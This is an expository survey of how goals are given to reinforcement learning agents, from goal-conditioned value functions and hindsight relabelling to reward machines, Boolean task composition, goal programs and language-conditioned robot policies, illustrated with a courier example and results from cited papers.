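A value function can also predict quantities unrelated to the agent's main task. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) defines a general value function by four choices: a policy to follow, a reward to add up, a rule for when to stop, and a final reward that depends on where it stops. In a board game, with a reward of 1 per move and a final reward of 0, the value function predicts how many more moves the game will last. If a runner's spouse mainly wants to know when the runner will get home for dinner, the stopping rule is arrival at home rather than the end of the race.

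*Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) describes a robot learning system that gives each question to a separate learner, called a demon. Prediction demons estimate what will happen under a given policy, while control demons learn how to achieve goals. All the demons learn at once from whatever the robot is doing. White, Modayil and Sutton report that in their earlier work a mobile robot learned thousands of general value functions in real time.

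Separate learners are no help with a goal that none of them has practised. If the courier has no experience with room 4 as a goal, all its entries for that goal are 0, however well it has learned to reach rooms 3 and 5. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) instead trains one neural network that takes both the state and the goal as inputs, and shows that the network can generalise to goals it was not trained on.

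In one of their training methods, Schaul and colleagues arrange the observed values in a grid with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They find a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each row and column, so that combining a row's embedding with a column's gives the value in that cell. They then train networks to produce these embeddings from the states and goals. For a new goal, the network produces an embedding, which is combined with each state's embedding to estimate the value in that state. In a corridor of 100 rooms, this should work well for room 41 if the courier has practised with rooms 40 and 42, because the values for neighbouring rooms are similar.

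### Turning failures into successes

In a long corridor, an agent early in training will still rarely reach the room it is sent to. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm would learn only that the shot failed, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

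Their method needs an achievement test for every goal and a rule that names, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. For the courier, that rule just returns the room number. Suppose the courier starts in room 3 with room 5 as its goal, moves left twice and runs out of time in room 1. The method then works like this:

1. Store both moves with the original goal, room 5. Both have a reward of 0.
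2. Replace the goal with one the courier did reach, such as room 1, and compute the rewards again. The move from 3 to 2 still gets 0, but the move from 2 to 1 now gets 1.
3. Store these relabelled copies alongside the originals.
4. Train the network on a random sample of stored moves, then start a new run.

Relabelling is possible because the goal affects which moves the courier chooses but not where those moves lead. The extra information comes from the courier knowing its own position. In a corridor of 100 rooms, a beginner learns almost nothing from failing to reach room 100, but it can learn up to 6.6 bits from the number of the room where it ended up.

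Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated this with a row of bits. The agent flips one bit at a time to turn a random starting row into a random target row, and gets −1 on every step until the two match. A standard deep Q-learning agent could solve this only for rows of up to 13 bits (8,192 possible states). With relabelling, the agent easily solved rows of up to 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ states). The solution is just to flip the bits that differ, so the experiment tests whether an agent can learn from very rare rewards rather than whether it can solve hard problems.

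In a more practical test from the same paper, a simulated robot arm pushes a box to a target, slides a puck to a target out of its reach, or lifts a box to a target in the air. The learning algorithm failed at all three tasks without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with it. For lifting, half of the training runs began with the box already in the gripper, though the researchers later found this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table. On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with small random errors added to the position readings, it succeeded in all five.

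Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards based on the distance between the object and its target, but these did worse than the plain success signal. Using them, the arm learned none of the tasks, even with relabelling. The researchers suggest this is partly because such rewards penalise moving the box the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch it at all. Even when only one goal mattered, the arm learned faster if the target varied between runs than if it was always the same.

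### Where relabelling misleads

Relabelling can make an agent overestimate how often a random action reaches a goal. Suppose a lift takes the courier to one of four floors, each equally likely, and the run ends there. The lift reaches floor 2 a quarter of the time, but relabelling records every ride that ends there as a success for the goal "floor 2", whatever the original goal was. If the owner requests the four floors equally often and the courier stores each ride once with the original goal and once with the relabelled one, 62.5% of the stored rides with the goal "floor 2" are successes. The courier would then prefer the lift to a ramp that always leads to floor 2 in six moves, because the ramp's discounted value is only 0.59.

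The proportion of relabelled experience also matters in predictable environments. Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results with four or eight relabelled copies of each move, using goals that the agent reached later in the same run. More copies left too little of the original experience. Vazaios et al. (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, which combined relabelling with AlphaZero-style search. The agent struggled to learn from rare rewards when too few samples were relabelled, but it forgot past experience and became less stable when there were too many.

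The method is still common. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) use it in all the agents they compare in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*. These agents' goals are typically positions given by two coordinates.

### Goals as weights on measurements

A goal can be a set of weights on measurements instead of a target state. In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016), an agent plays the shooting game Doom, and the weights apply to its ammunition, its health and the number of monsters it kills. With weights of (1, 1, −1), its goal is to have plenty of ammunition and health while killing as few monsters as possible.

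For each possible action, a network predicts how the three measurements will change over the next few seconds. The agent multiplies each predicted change by its weight and takes the action with the highest total. The network learns by comparing its predictions with what actually happens, so training is supervised and needs no separate reward.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one agent with the fixed goal (0.5, 0.5, 1) and two others with random weights, and then gave all three the same new goals. The results are averages at the end of games lasting up to a minute:

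| Goal (ammunition, health, kills) | Result | Trained on fixed weights | Trained on weights from 0 to 1 | Trained on weights from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Kills | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Kills | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Health | 2.7 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| (1, 1, −1) | Health | −2.0 | 4.4 | 83.6 |

The agents that practised with varied goals did nearly as well as the specialist on the original goal, and much better on most of the others. All three agents killed fewer monsters when kills were the only goal than when ammunition and health also counted. This is probably because they looked only about four seconds ahead, so an agent with no weight on ammunition or health had little incentive to save them.

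Predicting all three measurements also helped the agent learn. In a version of the game with varied wall textures, an agent that learned to predict all three averaged 22.6 kills, while one that learned to predict only kills averaged 10.3.

Goals here are limited to variables that the designers chose in advance. Users can set the three weights however they like, but they cannot use them to tell the agent to spare one particular monster or guard a door. As with any weighted sum, there are also some moderate compromises between the variables that no choice of weights will produce.

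### What a goal representation must keep

Target states can be much more detailed than three weights. If the owner shows the courier a photograph of how a room should look, the goal consists of thousands of pixel values, most of which don't affect what the courier should do. Researchers therefore often compress the goal into an embedding, which raises the question of what the compression may discard.

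Many methods keep whatever the value function needs in a goal representation, but this can leave out information the agent needs to choose an action. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example on a number line. Suppose the courier is in room 3 and its goal is room 2 or room 4. Both rooms are one move away and have a value of 1. A representation that keeps only the distance is enough to compute every value exactly, but the courier can't tell from it whether to go left or right. If the representation keeps only the direction, the courier always makes the correct move, although it can't tell how far it has to go.

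Hyeon and colleagues call a representation action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

Here S is the state, G the full goal, Z its compressed version and A the best action. The expression on the left measures how much someone who already knows S and Z would learn about the best action by seeing G. If the courier is in room 3 and the goal is equally likely to be room 2 or room 4, knowing only the distance leaves a gap of 1 bit. They prove that any such gap sets a minimum error for the policy, which no amount of data or training can remove.

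They checked this in a four-by-four grid where an agent moves one of two cubes, which is small enough to compute the gap exactly. Across many representations, success depended much more on keeping information about actions than about values. A representation that kept only directions did well, while one that kept only the value did not.

Their remedy is to train the representation together with the policy, so that it keeps what helps to predict good actions. They tested it on OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recordings, without practising themselves. The agents that use these representations have two levels, one of which sets intermediate targets for the other. These are the success rates on tasks in which a robot handles cubes or a mixed scene of objects:

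| Task | Value-based representation | Action-based representation | Single-level agent (GCIQL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% | 69% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% | 1% |
| Mixed scene | 56% | 78% | 53% |

The action-based representation did better than the value-based one in every row, and the gap was wider (53% against 5%) on a cube task with camera images. But GCIQL, a simpler agent without the upper level, did best with two cubes, so the representation is not the only thing that matters.

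The two-level agent also did poorly with uncompressed goals, even though they contain everything the policy needs. It succeeded 27% of the time with two cubes and 23% with three. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail in the goals, which makes it harder for the upper level to predict useful targets.

These results also roughly indicate how well agents do on goal-conditioned benchmarks in 2026. The best agent reached 81% on the mixed scene, but no agent exceeded 28% with four cubes, or 11% when the recordings were noisier. Agents that learn from recordings can reach many moderately complicated goals, but in this comparison they usually failed when they had to arrange several objects.

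A goal can also leave out information that matters for later steps. Serris and colleagues describe agents that reach an intermediate position in a state that makes it hard to continue. For example, a walking robot might reach the right spot while falling over, which would still count as success if the goal specified only two coordinates. One method they tested trains the agent to act towards a distant goal as it would towards a point on the way. It performed well in three of their five environments but had this problem with a hopping robot and a walking robot.

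### "Deliver it without breaking anything"

Some ordinary requests, such as "deliver the parcel to room 5 without breaking anything", are hard to express as a target state. If the goal is "parcel in room 5", the achievement test checks only the parcel's location, so the courier will drive through a vase if that saves a move. The owner can add "vase intact" to the goal, but "anything" also covers every other object in the building, including those she has forgotten about.

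She could instead specify the complete state of the building. This would protect the vase, but it would also fix the position of every chair and person, so the courier would fail whenever someone had moved. She means something closer to "change nothing except the parcel's position", which compares the end of the run with its beginning. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) mentions adding the difference between the current and initial states to the agent's input. The courier could then check for changes at the end, but it would fail the test if someone else broke the vase.

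If the courier breaks the vase on the way to room 5, relabelling changes the run's goal to "parcel in room 5, vase broken" and counts the run as a success. The courier therefore also learns how to break vases efficiently. This does no harm as long as nobody gives the courier that goal and the network distinguishes it from "parcel in room 5, vase intact".

### "Keep the room warm"

*Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion to Kaelbling's paper, describes "goals of achievement", where the agent has to reach a particular state as soon as possible. Keeping a room warm is a different kind of goal because the room has to stay in the desired state.

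Suppose a heating system can choose between a burst, which warms the room in one step but then leaves it cold for good, and steady heating, which takes three steps and keeps it warm. If the run ends with a reward of 1 as soon as the room is warm, as it does when the courier arrives, the burst is worth 1 and steady heating only 0.81. If the run continues and every cold step gives a reward of −1, the burst is worth −9 and steady heating −1.9.

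The target temperature is the same in both cases, so "20 degrees" isn't enough to specify what the agent should do. The goal also needs a rule for when the task ends, which Sutton and colleagues make an explicit part of each question. Andrychowicz and colleagues use two definitions of success in their experiments. In the bit-flipping task, the agent succeeds if it reaches the target at any point during the run, while the robot arm succeeds only if the object is near its target at the end.

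A target state can express "keep the room warm" if the reward covers every step. For other requests, such as "jump twice", the state must include a memory of earlier steps, as it did in the carpet task.

### Goals outside the training range

An agent may accept a goal as input without being able to pursue it. In the Doom experiment, the goal (1, 1, −1) contained a negative weight, which two of the three agents had never encountered. Both killed almost no monsters, as requested, but finished with little ammunition and health near zero. The agent that had practised with negative weights finished with 89 ammunition and 84 health.

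Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, note that generalising to new tasks in this way relies on the network's ability to interpolate between cases it has seen. This can work very well when the new cases combine familiar parts, as in the 50-bit task, where the agent had seen only a tiny fraction of the possible targets but had practised setting every bit to 0 and to 1. The courier has always found higher-numbered rooms to the right, so if the owner adds rooms 6 and 7 to the right of the corridor, it will probably set off in the correct direction, but it will probably also go right if room 7 is upstairs.

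### Who chooses the goal space

The designer usually decides which goals an agent can receive. Colas and colleagues find that in most work, designers define the goal space and its rewards by hand, for example as positions in a maze or target positions for blocks, with success measured by distance. In the robot arm experiments, the simulator tracks the box's rotation, but a goal consists only of three coordinates for the box's position, so none of the endlessly many possible goals can specify turning the box upside down.

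Some agents learn part of the goal space instead. A network can compress camera images, and any image it can represent can then serve as a goal. The agent gets a higher reward the closer its current view is to the target in compressed form. A few methods also learn the distance measure, for instance by estimating how many steps separate two states. The designer no longer has to list positions and objects, but Colas and colleagues point out that these methods still learn within a space fixed in advance, such as what the camera can see. The owner can use a picture to tell the courier that the parcel should be on the table in room 5, but not that it should weigh two kilos or arrive before noon.

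## Goals written in logic or as programs

No target state can express the request "Collect the parcel in room 2, then deliver it to room 5, and never enter room 4 while another robot is there." The final state, with the courier in room 5 with the parcel, looks the same whether or not the courier entered room 4 while another robot was there. Requests that involve order, prohibition, repetition or the word "until" concern the whole run, so the owner needs a language that can describe runs.

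### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is one such language. It starts from symbols that are true or false at each step, such as "room 2" for "the courier is in room 2", and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It also has operators for time. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, mention F for "eventually" and G for "always", and another common one is U for "until". Here are three formulas for the courier:

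| Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|
| F (room 2 and F room 5) | At some point the courier is in room 2, and later it is in room 5. |
| G not (room 4 and robot in room 4) | The courier is never in room 4 together with another robot. |
| (not room 5) U room 2 | The courier stays out of room 5 until it gets to room 2, which it must do eventually. |

Operators can also be nested. "G F room 1" requires the courier to keep coming back to room 1, however long it runs.

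Writing a request as a formula can expose a choice that the owner hadn't noticed. F (room 2 and F room 5) allows the courier to visit room 5 first, as long as it later goes to room 2 and then back to room 5. If she doesn't want that, she has to add the formula with "until".

A formula is true or false of an entire run. If the courier learned only whether the formula was true, it would again get at most one bit per run, so researchers often translate the formula into a device that follows the run step by step.

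### A reward machine for the courier

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a reward machine, which has a finite number of states, including a starting state. At each step, a labelling function (a set of detectors) identifies which symbols are true. These symbols and the machine's current state determine its next state and the reward. In their running example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations.

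The courier's request needs three symbols:

- *collected*: the courier picks up the parcel in room 2.
- *arrived*: the courier enters room 5.
- *clash*: the courier enters room 4 while another robot is there.

The machine has two working states, "no parcel yet" and "parcel on board", and two final states, "done" and "failed". It starts in "no parcel yet".

| Machine state | Symbols | Next state | Reward |
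|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel yet | *clash* | Failed | 0 |
| No parcel yet | *collected* | Parcel on board | 0 |
| No parcel yet | Anything else | No parcel yet | 0 |
| Parcel on board | *clash* | Failed | 0 |
| Parcel on board | *arrived* | Done | 1 |
| Parcel on board | Anything else | Parcel on board | 0 |

Suppose the courier can now wait as well as move, and picks up the parcel automatically when it enters room 2. It starts in room 3 and moves left, which makes *collected* true and switches the machine to "parcel on board". It returns to room 3, sees another robot in room 4, waits for it to leave, and moves right twice. The last move makes *arrived* true, so the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops.

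If the courier's state contains only the position of each robot, this reward is not Markov. Stepping from room 4 into room 5 earns 1 on some runs and 0 on others, depending on whether the courier has been to room 2. Adding the machine's state to the courier's state makes the reward Markov. The reward and the machine's next state depend only on the machine's current state and the current symbols, and the symbols depend only on the latest move, so the rest of the history is irrelevant. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that every policy has the same expected return in this enlarged world as in the original task.

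This is the repair that worked for the carpets, with the memory written down as a small diagram. Ordinary Q-learning can then solve the task. With a discount of 0.9 and no other robot about, the values and best moves are:

| Room | No parcel yet | Parcel on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 (right) | 0.729 (right) |
| 3 | 0.729 (left) | 0.9 (right) |
| 4 | 0.656 (left) | 1 (right) |

The best move in rooms 3 and 4 depends on the machine's state, so a table with one row per room could not represent this policy.

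Toro Icarte and colleagues also argue that since someone has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide the program from the agent. If the courier enters room 5 without the parcel, it gets a reward of 0, but it can look up in the reward machine that the same move would have earned 1 with the parcel, and update its estimate for that case too. As with relabelled goals, this works because the machine's state doesn't affect where a move leads.

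A reward machine has finite memory. It can count up to three parcels by having a state for each number, but it can't compare two counts that may grow without limit, as the goal "visit room 2 exactly as often as room 5" requires. Formally, it can distinguish only between histories that regular expressions can tell apart.

### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

An agent normally needs new training for each new reward machine. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) identifies a class of goals that an agent can combine without further training.

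Suppose rooms 1 and 5 have a charger, rooms 3 and 5 have a printer, and the courier is in room 2. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, stopping in a suitable room gives 2, and stopping anywhere else gives 0. If the courier has learned an ordinary value function for each task, both functions assign room 2 a value of 1.9, because there is a charger one room to the left and a printer one room to the right. Neither value contains information about room 5, the only room with both a charger and a printer.

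Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use an extended value function, which, like Q(s, a, g), has a separate value for each place where the agent could stop. To combine two tasks with "and", the agent takes the smaller of the two values for each place, and for "or" it takes the larger. For "not", it takes the value the place would have if every room were suitable, adds the value it would have if none were, and subtracts its value for the task.

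| Stop in room | Charger | Printer | Charger and printer | Charger or printer | No charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.3 |

The courier heads for the room with the highest value in the relevant column. For "charger and printer" that is room 5, although the courier never trained on this task.

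The proof that such combinations are optimal assumes that the tasks share the same world, that each action always has the same result, and that the tasks differ only in the rewards for end states. The usual laws of logic all hold only if the end rewards also have just two possible values. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that breaking these assumptions did little harm in further experiments.

An agent that has learned two base tasks can do 16 logical combinations of them. In a simple video game with objects of two shapes and three colours, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

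The table contains a lot of repetition. Every value for a suitable room is 2 minus the penalty for getting there, and every other value is 0 minus that penalty. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that two learned value functions are therefore always enough, one for the task in which every goal is rewarded and one for the task in which none is. The agent can apply "and", "or" and "not" to the lists of suitable rooms, then take each suitable room's value from the first function and every other room's value from the second.

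They also show that this can fail when actions have random results. Suppose a lift stops at floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability, while the stairs reliably lead to whichever floor the agent chooses. Reaching the right floor gives a reward of 1, and taking the stairs subtracts 0.3. If only one of the floors is the goal, the stairs have a value of 0.7 and the lift 0.5. Taking the larger value for "floor 1 or floor 2" again gives 0.7 for the stairs and 0.5 for the lift, but the lift's true value is 1 because either floor is acceptable. In the worst case, every set of acceptable goals needs its own policy, and the number of sets doubles with each additional goal.

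In this algebra, "and" means that one end state meets both conditions, so it can't express a sequence such as "go to a charger and then to a printer". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe a later system, Skill Machines, that handles such sequences by using a reward machine to run one combined goal after another.

### Goals as programs

Engineers came up with the goals described so far. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied the goals people come up with on their own. They put participants in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks and furniture, and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. After excluding duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, they had 98 games.

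They then translated every game by hand into a small programming language. Each program has sections for what has to happen and for scoring, and may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. The conditions use predicates such as "in", "on" and "agent holds", and time words such as "then" and "until". Throwing a ball into a bin becomes a sequence in which the player holds the ball, then the ball is in motion and out of the player's hands, then it is in the bin. An interpreter modelled on reward machines runs the program on a recording of someone playing and produces the score.

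*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) collected 394 more goals in a game where players launch a ball. One participant gave 5 points for getting the ball over the conveyor belts without hitting a portal, 10 for landing it in the top bin, and −5 for hitting the portal. A shot that does the first two scores 15. Programs in the language can also count how often something happens and do arithmetic with the result, which suits goals such as "stack as many blocks as possible". A language model drafted the translations of these 394 goals into programs, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

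The bedroom games reused a few parts heavily. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. Several games involved stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues used the programs to build a generator of new games. It scores each program on 89 features, using weights learned by comparing the human games with randomly damaged copies. An evolutionary search then repeatedly alters programs and keeps the highest-scoring one of each type. Some of the resulting games were of a type that a participant had also invented ("matched"), and the others were not ("unmatched").

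According to the paper's 2024 preprint, 100 people rated human, matched and unmatched games on five-point scales without knowing which was which. These are the estimated differences in rating for four of the seven questions:

| Question | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |

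No difference between the human and matched games was statistically significant. But each estimate is uncertain by about 0.3 points and the raters often disagreed, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for the human games. The unmatched games were clearly worse on understanding, fun and human-likeness. Some combined parts that make sense separately but don't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and arranging blocks.

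The participants were told to invent something that could be scored, which favours goals that can be written as programs. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

### The form and meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho distinguish a reward from its meaning, and this distinction applies to all these goal languages. They borrow their terms from linguistics. Syntax is the rules for building larger goals out of smaller ones, and semantics is what the goals stand for.

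They illustrate the difference with a rat and three pieces of cheese. When the rat's goal is to get a big cheese and a small blue one, its best path bends to one side to pick up the blue cheese. When the goal is the big cheese and a small pink one, the path bends to the other side. Averaging the two paths gives a straight line to the big cheese that misses both small ones. A rat that combines the goals before working out how to act collects all three. Similarly, the separate charger and printer tasks send the courier in opposite directions from room 2, but the combined goal sends it to room 5.

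Two goals can also differ in form but mean much the same thing. Abel and Ho give the example of eating out less and cooking at home more. The second may be easier to plan for, because a person can start from one dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid.

Some changes to a reward function are guaranteed to preserve its meaning in this sense. The best known is potential-based shaping, which Abel and Ho credit to Ng and colleagues (1999). The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every move. This fixes the earlier bonus that made the courier step in and out of room 4 forever. If room 4 has a potential of 0.5 and every other room 0, the courier gains 0.45 for entering room 4 and loses 0.5 for leaving it. From room 4, finishing is now worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and going back and forth forever is worth −0.5. The difference is 1,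 the same as without any bonus.

Abel and Ho compare goal languages by how easy they make computation and by how much they can express. On the first point they ask mainly whether a language supports dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Some of their entries are:

| Goal language | Dynamic programming | Expressive range |
|---|---|---|
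| Markov reward | Yes | The baseline |
| First-order logic | Yes | Same as Markov reward |
| Temporal logic | Yes | Wider, including order in time |
| Limits on averages | Yes | Wider |
| Strict priorities | No | Wider |
| Reward programs | Varies | Wider, including order in time |

Temporal logic can express more goals, but some of them require a much larger table. If the courier has to collect ten parcels in any order, a reward machine has to track which ones the courier already has, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Each needs its own copy of the courier's table. A "yes" in the middle column means that the standard methods apply, even if they have to fill an enormous table.

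### Every symbol needs a detector

The courier's reward machine uses the symbols *collected*, *arrived* and *clash*. The owner can write infinitely many reward machines with these symbols, but none can penalize breaking the vase in room 3, because no symbol represents it. A reward machine is limited to its predefined vocabulary, just as an ordinary reward function is limited to its predefined variables.

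*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states that the labelling function has to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If two runs produce the same sequence of symbols, but the vase survives in only one of them, no machine that reads those symbols can reward the runs differently.

Someone also has to build the detectors. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use hand-made detectors that read the simulator's internal data. They compare an agent without detectors to an employee told to "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*", who understands the grammar but can't follow the instruction without knowing what the two nouns mean.

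*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the symbols in a reward machine with formulas over the agent's raw observations. This removes the need for a separate labelling function and gets the same results as existing reward machine methods. It is convenient when the observation is something like a room number, but writing a formula over camera pixels that picks out a broken vase would be far harder.

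Detectors can instead be learned from examples. Li and colleagues train a neural network on recordings to predict which symbols are true at each step, using labels supplied with the recordings. The agent can then run any reward machine over those symbols to compute its own rewards. In a simulated robot workshop with drawers and boxes, each recording involved at most one box, but the agent still learned to pick up three boxes in a given order. On a task that rewards holding up a red box for as long as possible, it scored 1,538, while the best recording scored 736. The agent scored zero on all the workshop tasks when its rewards came from a network trained to predict the reward for whole tasks, without separate symbols.

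This is good evidence that an agent can learn a vocabulary once and reuse it in goals that nobody demonstrated. But the vocabulary was fixed in advance, and in these experiments a hand-written program supplied the labels. Li and colleagues suggest that human annotators could supply them instead.

More recent systems get both the symbols and the detectors from large pretrained models. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses such models to turn a description in ordinary language into a reward machine. Parac and Ardon (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that its detectors are written from the environment's source code, which a real building doesn't have. *RM-VLM* uses a language model to choose the symbols and write the machine, and a vision-language model to detect the symbols in images. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert, and in the other six it was malformed.

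They tested the detectors separately, by training agents with expert-written symbols and machines. The results below are success rates for a simulated robot arm. In the first column of results, the image model judged the whole task at once instead of detecting individual symbols.

| Task | Model judges whole task | Model detects symbols | Perfect detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
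| Close both and lock them | 9% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 2% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0% | 73% | 72% |

The image model did as well as perfect detectors on three of the tasks. It did worse on the remaining one, the only task that required it to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which it recognised least reliably.

Small detector errors matter because they can have a lasting effect on the machine's state. Suppose the *clash* detector gives a false alarm on 2% of steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, and a single one puts the courier's machine in the "failed" state permanently.

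Parac and Ardon therefore have the agent keep a probability for each machine state. If real clashes happen on 1% of steps, and the detector catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm on 2% of the other steps, an alarm is genuine with probability 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31%. The agent moves 31% of its probability to "failed" and continues. In a grid world where 2% of labels were wrong, this raised the success rate from 55% to 79% on one task and from 70% to 85% on another. The calculation requires each detector's error rates, which Parac and Ardon estimate from a small set of correctly labelled recordings.

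These results considerably weaken the vocabulary objection. An owner who remembers the vase can add the words "the vase is broken", and an image model may well recognise the pieces even if nobody has programmed a detector for them. But she still has to remember the vase, and the model can detect only visible differences, so it can't detect the history that makes the vase her grandmother's.

Li and colleagues add that a formal language defines precisely how its symbols combine, but the symbols themselves can still be ambiguous. The courier's *clash* is true if the courier enters room 4 while another robot is there. If the other robot enters while the courier is already there, *clash* stays false and the machine carries on, which may not be what the owner meant.

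## Goals stated in ordinary language

The courier's owner would rather just say, "Put the parcel somewhere safe and let me know when it's done." To act on a sentence like this, an agent needs five things:

- A language that can state the goal. English can state far more goals than three weights or a reward machine with three symbols.
- A link from words to things in the world. The agent has to recognise what counts as a parcel and as a safe place.
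- An achievement test. During training, its result becomes the reward. Afterwards, the agent needs some such test to know when to stop.
- The competence to reach the goal, such as being able to open a locker.
- A disposition to adopt the goal, so that the sentence changes what the agent does.

The courier with table entries for every room has all five, but only for goals that are room numbers. When goals are stated in ordinary language, an agent can easily have some of the five without the others. For example, a courier might recognise a locker and be able to open it, but still drive to room 5 because it always has.

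### Policies that read the instruction

The most direct method is to give the sentence to a goal-conditioned policy as its goal. A network turns the words into numbers, which the policy receives together with the camera image.

*SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that plays 3D video games using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, learned language only from annotated recordings of people playing, so it could follow only instructions that used the annotations' vocabulary. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which Google had already trained on large amounts of text and images. The team then trained it on human gameplay, and finally with rewards on tasks that a program could check. In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as SIMA 1 and almost as often as human players.

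All the gameplay instructions in SIMA 2's training were in English, but the agent also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. If a user sends emojis of an axe and a tree, it chops down a tree. These are selected examples rather than success rates, but English gameplay can't have taught the agent French, so this ability must come from Gemini's earlier training.

Testing whether the agent had achieved a goal was harder. In research environments, a program can read the game's internal state to check a goal such as "lift the cube". Commercial games rarely make that state available, so the team wrote programs that mostly look for text on the screen, which works only if the game displays text when the event happens. For the many goals that a user can state but no program can check, five people rate each recording.

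A robot policy can also have a high success rate without being disposed to follow its instructions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies in simulation. With the usual instructions for picking up objects, the policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. The researchers then kept each scene the same but asked for a different object that was also visible and within reach. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in only 0.5% to 13%. Two of the policies gave similar results on real robots.

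The new instruction did reach the policies' networks. Simple classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained on the networks' internal activity could identify the requested object with high accuracy. A lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation, because all the objects appeared in the simulation's training data.

A likelier cause is that robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn what to do from the picture alone. *LangForce* (2026) reports that, across 24 tasks, a robot model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, while one trained with them succeeded 47.8% of the time. Instructions matter more when the picture doesn't reveal the task. When Jiang and colleagues replaced instructions with random sentences, one policy's success fell from 98% to 65% on tasks that each have their own scene, but to 12% on tasks that share a scene.

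Training on several goals in the same scene should help, and relabelling does this automatically when the goals are target states. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also finds that robots fall back on familiar tasks, and it proposes a remedy that doesn't require retraining the original model. The remedy runs a second policy that doesn't receive the instruction, then combines the two policies' actions so that the instruction has more influence.

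Agents also have difficulty following instructions about how to do a task. A robot may take the parcel to room 5 as asked but ignore "go slowly and keep to the left". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) finds this weakness in all the models it tests, including some designed to follow instructions better. It suggests that the training data is responsible, because each recording usually has a single instruction that names only the task.

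### Reward code written by a model

The sentence can also be used to produce a reward function. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with GPT-5, a model that can process both text and images. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The method works like this:

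1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, seven in this case. One of them is to place both hands on the back of the box.
2. It writes eight candidate reward functions as program code (four for simpler tasks). The code reads quantities such as positions and contact from the simulator and adds up weighted scores for the subtasks.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
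4. GPT-5 examines videos of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the scores.
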